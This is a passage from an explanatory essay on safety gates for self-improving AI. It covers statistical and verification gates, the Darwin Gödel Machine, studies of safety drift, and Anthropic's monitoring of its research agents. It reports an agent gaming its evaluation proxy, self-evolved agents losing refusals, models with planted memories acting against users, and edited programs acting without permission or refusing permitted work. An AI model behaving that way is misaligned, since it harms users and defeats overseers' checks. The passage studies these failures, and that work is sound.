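Here δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th proposal if the proposal is unsafe, and TPRₙ, the true positive rate, is the probability of acceptance if the proposal is safe. The first condition keeps the total risk finite. The second excludes gates that in effect stop accepting changes.

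A classifier examines some features of a proposal and labels it safe or unsafe. Scrivens assumes that the two kinds overlap, so that a classifier can't find any set of feature values that occurs among safe proposals but never among unsafe ones. A standard inequality then gives

TPRₙ ≤ C δₙ^β,

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how much the two kinds overlap.

Suppose the classifier reduces the features to one score, and the scores of safe and unsafe proposals form two bell curves of equal width whose averages are one standard deviation apart. The inequality then holds with β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.7. If δₙ shrinks as 1/*n*², the gate's total risk is finite, but TPRₙ is at most 2.7/*n*^(4/3). These rates add up to less than 10, so even if every proposal from then on were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten in total, on average.

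This argument covers risks that shrink like 1/*n*^*p* with *p* > 1. Scrivens acknowledges that the argument can fail for risks whose sum is only just finite, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), so the preprint also gives an exact limit for any finite number of steps. If the risks δₙ may total at most B over N steps, the best classifier takes an equal risk of B/N at each step, and the limit is N times the true positive rate it can achieve at that risk.

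For a million steps with B = 1, δ is one in a million. The classifier must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe score. Only 87 in a million safe proposals score that high, so the classifier can accept at most about 87 over the million steps. Scrivens contrasts this with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that requires a proof of safety.

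A budget of B = 1 isn't very safe. It equals the one-in-a-million risk repeated a million times, so if every proposal were unsafe, there would be a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With B = 0.01, the classifier's limit falls to about 2.

The limit also depends heavily on how well the features separate safe proposals from unsafe ones. If the averages for the two kinds were four standard deviations apart instead of one, the limit would be about 226,000. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems, so the features used there carried almost no information about safety. Better evidence can increase the separation. If sixteen independent tests each separate the two kinds by one standard deviation, their average score separates them by four. The theorem therefore limits a gate whose evidence about each proposal stays fixed, but a firm can often run more tests.

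### How far a verifier can travel

Scrivens's verifier measures how far a modified planner's parameters are from the original's. Suppose the original planner never needs more than 360 litres of fuel on any day in a fixed list, which leaves a margin *m* of 40 litres below the 400-litre limit. Suppose also that moving its parameters by one unit changes its fuel use on any of those days by at most L = 8 litres. Every planner within *m*/L = 5 units of the original then stays within the limit on those days. The verifier accepts every planner within that distance and rejects all others, so it never accepts one that breaks the limit on the listed days.

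The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of one million safe proposals, though Scrivens does not say so. The measured acceptance rates were lower, at 28.6% for a 240-parameter controller and 35.2% for the language model GPT-2. At those rates, the verifier would accept 286,000 and 352,000 proposals, still far more than 87.

More seriously, the comparison counts safe changes whether or not they improve anything. Every planner in the ball is within five units of the original, even after a million accepted changes. By Scrivens's own calculations, the ball has room for 11.6 ordinary training steps in a toy model, but only 2.3 in a model the size of Qwen-7B (about seven billion parameters). A verifier that accepts only planners in one ball can therefore satisfy the second condition for ever while the system hardly changes.

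In the GPT-2 experiment, Scrivens counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and the worst raised perplexity by about 0.05. Of the 100 changes outside the ball, 8 were unsafe, so the gate would have rejected 92 safe changes.

A system can travel further by checking a new point near the edge of the ball and drawing another ball around it. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports 42 such moves while fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model covered a distance of 234 times the radius of one ball over 200 steps without a detected violation. If the balls were all the same size, the model could get only about 43 radii from its starting point, so either some balls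 were larger or the 234 figure measures the length of a winding path.

The guarantee for this run depends on estimates of L, which Scrivens multiplied by five for safety. If the estimates are still too low, every ball could be too large. Each new centre also has to pass the original safety check, which the experiment doesn't show to be adequate. If the check can make mistakes, the risk accumulates from one ball to the next.

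Scrivens concludes that self-improving AI needs verification instead of classification. But a classifier could use distance from the original planner as a feature and accept exactly the same ball of planners as the verifier. The overlap assumption would then fail, because every planner in the ball is safe. The important difference between the two gates is whether they have enough information to identify some safe changes with certainty.

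### Keeping the family of models small

Comparing planners on the same test data creates a different risk, because if the firm tries enough rewrites, one will eventually do well by luck. Wang and colleagues use a measure of how flexible a family of rules is to work out when learning can still come with a guarantee.

Suppose the planner predicts from a van's departure time whether it will be late. One family contains every rule of the form "late if it leaves after time *t*". For a single departure, some rule predicts "late" and another "on time", but for two departures, no rule can predict that the earlier van will be late and the later one on time. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of examples for which its rules can produce every possible combination of answers, so this family has a VC dimension of 1.

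Wang and colleagues use polynomials to show how capacity can grow. The class of rules that predict lateness from the sign of a degree-*d* polynomial in departure time has VC dimension *d* + 1. If the system raises the degree whenever that improves the fit, it may reach degree 99. It can then match the outcomes of any 100 journeys with different departure times, even if those outcomes were random coin tosses. A perfect fit is then no evidence that it will predict the next journey correctly.

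Their main theorem is that a system is guaranteed to be able to learn from enough independent data, drawn from any fixed source, if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because an endless series of versions could include a rule to match any data even if each version contained just one rule and so had a VC dimension of 0.

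This is a worst-case guarantee, so a system that exceeds the limit loses it but may still learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than such theorems can justify.

Their two-gate rule keeps the guarantee. The capacity gate accepts a change only if the new rules belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation gate requires

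new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ),

where both errors come from data that the system didn't train on. The number ε is the most by which the measured error of any rule in the fixed family should differ from its true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. If ε is 1 percentage point and τ is 0.5, the new error must be at least 2.5 points lower. Luck could account for 2 of those points, if the old error looks a point too high and the new one a point too low, but the remaining 0.5 is real.

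Here the risk doesn't grow with the number of changes. If the validation data represent the whole family to within ε, every comparison is reliable. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, the risk is still 1% after a million attempts, just as a million decisions depended on one possible bug in the firm's gate. The system can reuse the same validation data, provided the designers fix the family and thresholds before looking at the data.

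The rule requires a lot of data and limits progress. With K = 100 and ε = 0.01, it needs roughly a million validation examples, ignoring a constant factor. Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so a system that starts with a 10% error, in a family whose best member has a 4% error, can make at most 12 accepted changes. To improve further, it needs a larger family and more data.

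The rule also works only while the system can't weaken it. The current version of the paper reports no experiments, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to calculate a useful capacity limit for an AI that can change its architecture, tools and learning rule together. Even a planner that predicts more accurately could still break the fuel limit.

### A gate with an error budget

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof required by Schmidhuber's machine with a statistical test. The machine tries the current and proposed versions on the same cases and accepts the new version only if there is strong enough evidence that it is better.

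The revised version of the paper limits the chance of accepting any change that isn't an improvement to 5% over the machine's whole life. It does this by limiting the error probability of the *k*th test that could lead to an acceptance to 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The changes don't have to be independent, and each proposal may depend on earlier results, as long as every test is valid given what has already happened.

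One of the tests works like a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fifth of what it has on each trial. Its money is multiplied by 1.2 if the new version does better and by 0.8 if it does worse. If the new version is no better, the money can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The money must reach 40 units for the first proposal to be accepted, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth.

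This strictness makes small improvements hard to accept. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the gate can run at most 512 trials, a change that does better in 55% of trials has a 23.6% chance of passing as the first candidate but only 4.6% as the tenth. A better test would help, but no test with the same limits on errors and trials could raise these chances above 62% and 14.6%.

The firm could instead run longer tests. Under a standard statistical bound, the number of trials needed to confirm an improvement of a given size grows only with the logarithm of the required certainty, so the millionth proposal would need about eight times as many trials as the first. Longer tests are a good answer to the claim that errors must accumulate when a gate relies on evidence instead of proof. They also avoid Scrivens's limit, because the amount of evidence gathered per proposal increases.

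Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for gates that don't collect more evidence. If each test can draw on only a bounded amount of new evidence, the expected total number of acceptances is finite. For 512 trials per test, however, their limit has more than 150 digits, which is too large to help predict when a real system would stop improving.

In one experiment, the machine adjusted how finely a numerical method divided up 36 integrals, and a change counted as better if it brought more of them within a set accuracy. Wu and colleagues ran this 2,000 times with each of four rules:

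| Rule for accepting changes | Runs that accepted a bad change | Final success rate | Evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening test only | 76.5% | 75.82% | about 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within the lifetime budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

A second test was clearly worth having, but the lifetime budget blocked useful changes without any visible benefit. In simulations of 40 rounds, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken acceptance from between 3.35% and 3.95% to 0.20% or less, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. When the larger improvements were still fairly small, it accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for separate 5% tests. A lifetime budget matters more over a million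 rounds than over 40, but no experiment in the paper is nearly that long.

Wu and colleagues also tested the gate while training an image classifier. The first proposed change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 test comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the gate's test it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of images, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better than the version the gate kept.

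The original 2025 version had a more impressive main result, a certified gain of 5.5 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-100. The revised version no longer counts this gain as certified. The 5.5 points came from a comparison with a different baseline, and a matched comparison gives an average gain of 1.5 points. The error budget couldn't have prevented this mistake, because it limits the effects of chance and depends on the gate comparing the right things.

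The budget also does not limit how bad an accepted change can be. Suppose a rewritten planner delivers two more parcels a day on average but exceeds the fuel limit on one day in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 days would probably confirm the improvement, but it would have a 90% chance of including no violation. To be 95% confident that violations are rarer than one day in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 trial days without a violation. Without the fuel routine, it would have to repeat that trial after every rewrite that could affect fuel use.

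## What self-improving systems have done in practice

Few developers would run 30,000 trials before every rewrite, and most people who build self-improving systems accept much less evidence. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires, because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their machine makes a change and then tests the new version on programming tasks.

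### A coding agent that edits its own code

The machine starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model. The model decides what to do, and the program gives it two tools, one that runs commands and one that displays and edits files. Each round has five steps:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
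2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. Children that do well enough go on to larger sets, of up to 200 tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the machine discards it.

The gate in the last step is very loose, since a child can join the archive with a lower score than its parent. In one experiment, the best agent's lineage included two such children, and the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate would have rejected both. Accepting low-scoring agents does little harm here, because the archive only stores them and nobody has to use them.

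Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the machine for 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests changes to existing Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to guide the search. On the whole of Polyglot, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Some shrinkage is normal, because when dozens of agents are tested on the same few tasks, the top score is usually due partly to luck.

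Evaluators have since judged SWE-bench Verified flawed. In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues already thought that language models had probably seen its tasks in training. That casts more doubt on the scores than on the gain, since the first and best agents used the same model. Better evidence comes from tasks and models not used in the search. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a 200-task sample of SWE-bench, while the original agent solved 19%.

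The improvements were modest engineering changes. The agents learned to view a file by lines and to replace a short string instead of the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best one.

Two comparisons tested whether the machine's design mattered. In the first, the original agent wrote every change instead of its improved successors, and the gains soon tapered off. In the second, the machine kept no archive and always edited its latest version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The first comparison is some evidence of recursive self-improvement, because agents that had become better at coding also made better changes to themselves. This is still far from an intelligence explosion, since a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and the resulting agent performed below the best commercial systems of the time.

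The language model and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed throughout, so the agents couldn't lower the standard for their successors by editing those rules. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran every agent in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer, with strict time limits and a record of every change. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour, though the machine has gamed its own evaluation by raising its proxy score without raising its true score.

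These results are about capability. The main experiments did not test whether the best agent would still refuse a harmful request that the first agent refused. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warned that if the tests leave out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that scores well can still produce descendants that perform poorly. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks but its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 55%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A. Wang and others at the Saudi university KAUST introduced the Huxley–Gödel Machine in 2025, which favours B because it scores an agent by the performance of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the method.

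The machine must choose which branch to extend before it has much evidence about any of them. For each branch, it draws a random guess at the success rate from the range that fits the results so far, then extends the branch with the highest guess. A branch with 6 successes in 10 attempts has a wider range than one with 60 in 100, so its guess is sometimes high enough for the machine to extend it. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the machine picks the better branch more often.

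A theorem accompanying the method states that, under certain assumptions, a machine with access to the true value of this measure could do whatever a Gödel machine does. This is plausible, because a Gödel machine also evaluates a rewrite by everything it leads to. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet. The real machine has to estimate that value from existing descendants, so it relies on induction rather than the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses.

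*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, places both machines in the same line of work as Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Other successors leave less of the system fixed. The hyperagents of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, for example, can also edit their improvement procedure. They were designed this way because the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. This is reasonable when the tasks are programming, but a planner that finds better delivery routes doesn't become a better programmer as a result.

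### Refusals that fade

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training still works after an agent has improved itself at ordinary tasks. Different agents could change their model's parameters, their memory, their tools, or their workflow (the order in which an agent calls the model and combines its answers).

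The memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that extracts general strategies from its past attempts. The agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds while its language model stayed the same. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before those rounds, but 54.4% when given its new strategies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow searched for 20 rounds for a better way to solve harmless programming exercises. The initial workflow had the model generate one answer, and the final one had it generate three and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues traced this to the combining step, which tended to select the most detailed answer. In one case, it selected a program that would have contacted the attacker's server over one that only printed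 a simulated attack. The original workflow already failed to refuse most harmful requests, but the example shows how a reasonable rule for choosing good code can also select harmful code.

Changes to parameters had a similar effect. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training itself, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps and found that it declined gradually.

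The decline caused by memory could be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, so the first 50 rounds would have given an observer no warning. Shortly before round 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

These experiments vary in how well they show that self-modification caused the harm. The comparisons of refusals before and after self-modification are useful because the test stayed the same. The memory experiment can't fully separate the effect of what SE-Agent learned from the effect of adding text to its instructions. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences by hand and gave them to seven leading models as memories. Several models acted against the interests of the user or the company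 in more than 60% of cases, while none did so without the memories. The memories clearly caused the change, but the researchers chose them, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often agents would acquire such memories by themselves.

The results on tools are weaker evidence of drift. Shao and colleagues found that agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of tests in which they could make a tool for one task and reuse it in a riskier one. The researchers built each of the 25 tests around a known type of vulnerability and didn't compare the agents with earlier, safer versions, so the result doesn't show that the agents had become more careless.

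Simple repairs helped only partly. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

Two studies found that self-modification made agents less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that this happened even when agents learned only from harmless experience, in runs of up to 800 steps. Giving them experience of refusing reduced the unsafe behaviour, but they then refused too many harmless requests. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had modified themselves with agents that had not, over 3,435 attempts each. The modified agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%) and the unmodified agents had 833 (24%). Most of the failures would therefore probably have happened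 without self-modification, but it added about a third more. The modified agents also completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and setting. The benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure, so neither failure rate describes everyday use.

*SAHOO* (2026) reports more hopeful results from a system that monitors drift and enforces constraints during self-improvement. It reports that the system improved by 13% on average and stayed aligned. But the comparison with unmonitored self-improvement is only "implicit", based on the expectation that an unmonitored system would drift more. Without a direct comparison, it's hard to know how much the safeguards contributed.

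How safety is measured also affects what a system learns. *PRECEPT* (2026) points out that a program that rejects every input will pass every security test. The paper's score therefore counts a coding agent's security only when the code works.

These studies come closer to testing goal stability than the capability scores do, but they test behaviour, and refusing harmful requests is only one part of what designers want. They also don't refute Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, which assumes an agent that judges each change by its present goal. SE-Agent recorded strategies that had helped it repair software, and no step checked whether those strategies would make it refuse harmful requests less often. It resembles the "ignorant" agent of Everitt and colleagues in this respect. Present systems can therefore lose a safeguard through changes made for another purpose.

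### When an old test result keeps an unsafe program running

A program may keep running even after a gate detects that it has failed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how this happens in small programs that need permission for each protected action. The original program, called the founder, checks for permission every time. Language models then edited it over several generations, often to reduce the overhead of the checks.

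Some programs saved money by remembering a permission and checking it again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. These programs passed all the original tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw the permission without changing the version number. The founder still worked correctly, but 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited now acted without permission. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

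The delivery planner could fail in the same way if it saved time by reading each van's fuel consumption once a month. This shortcut would work until the firm started attaching trailers on busy days.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues followed 48 histories in which the rules changed after eight rounds, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive, together with another open-source system. When they chose which program to run by its recorded scores, 22 of the histories kept the same unsafe program through round 100. Each of those archives also contained a correct program, but the unsafe one still had the better score from before the change. When they retested the stored programs under the new rules, they selected a correct one in all 48 histories. Separate tests with new combinations of events still found 6 of the 48 selected programs unsafe, so retesting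 can miss failures that its tests don't cover.

A second problem arose when every proposal was bad, because the usual rule is then to keep the present program. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each propose two replacements per program. Both replacements failed for 6 programs with GPT and 8 with Claude. In all of these cases, keeping the present program left an unsafe one running, whereas going back to the founder restored safety.

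This exposes a gap in the simple account of gates. A sound gate offers little protection if the program already running is bad. If the world changes so that the current version no longer meets the limit, the inductive argument for the invariant loses its first step, and a gate that examines only changes to the program won't detect the problem.

Which version a model edited also affected recovery. Three other language models tried to repair the 42 failed programs. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with 1 when they edited the founder. Most of the difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder.

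In a larger experiment, programs that were fully tested from the start all ended up correct and still saved more than 43% of the founder's running costs on average. So did programs that could return to an earlier version only if it passed the current tests. These savings don't include the cost of the tests, which could exceed the savings if a program ran only a few times.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three advantages that a developer may not have: their founder was correct, people had written down exactly what counted as permission, and the models doing the editing never changed. A laboratory that trains large language models has backups of old models but no version that it knows to be correct.

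### How the laboratories improve their models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement more strictly than most writers do, as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it has not reached this point. It reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though this measures the amount of code, not its value.

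In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The scale runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where it works fully autonomously. At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No area had reached level 5. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI's work.

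This loop differs from the program imagined in the early debates, which would rewrite its own code, approve the result and carry on as the new version. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber wanted to "eliminate the restrictive need for human effort", including in the search for proofs. At Anthropic, many AI agents write code and help with research, but people remain in control, and the result is another model. Claude helps build a successor but doesn't have to prove that it is trustworthy or decide whether to hand over to it.

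The difference also changes how risk adds up. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If each new model counts as one change, the company makes a few changes a year, and people can spend weeks testing each one. But Anthropic also counted more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August. Most of them probably had no effect on any future model's goals, but if one in a million introduced a harmful error into the training process, that would be about a thousand errors in a month.

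### How much faster?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks to examine whether this help makes AI progress faster, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It found that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After taking other evidence into account, METR estimated the speed-up at about twofold, but thought anything from 1.3-fold to threefold was possible.

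METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain too. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

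The estimated speed-up has risen quickly as newer models have entered the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's findings, lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, then about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and then METR's 1.9. Part of the increase to 1.9 came from including models that Anthropic had not released.

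The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but it wasn't confident of this conclusion, and its view of the likely obstacles had changed several times during the study.

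The study bears on the old dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky because it is evidence that a developer can noticeably speed up its research with its own AI. It covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show that one developer will leave the rest behind, and OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. A doubling of pace also doesn't show that each model speeds up the next by more than the last one did, which an intelligence explosion would require. The figures don't measure whether the models' goals stay the same.

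### Monitoring and outside review

Anthropic's safeguards rely on monitoring its agents, about 30,000 of which were running at once on its most-used internal platform in August. An online monitor examines each action before an agent carries it out, and a second system reviews the records later. Business Today reports that the online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, blocking more than 21,000 in total that month. The second system flagged one or two records in every thousand, and about 50 urgent cases a week reached human reviewers.

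These numbers, which Anthropic reported itself, show how often the monitors intervened but not how often they failed to intervene when they should have. To estimate how many harmful decisions the monitors miss, Anthropic would need to plant known faults and count how many the monitors catch, or have people check a large random sample of the decisions that passed.

A laboratory could also make a safety case for the whole process, as safety-critical industries have long done. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition is difficult to apply to self-improvement if "deploy" means public release. METR found that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so a safety case that began at public release would come after those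 models had already helped to build their successors.

In an outside review in May, METR (2026) assessed one such argument, the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and question framing of the staff survey on which the report relied. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially.

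METR's November study had much better access, but readers can check little of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

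The redactions matter because Anthropic's own safety policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of research as a threshold. After reading the study and the policy together, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.
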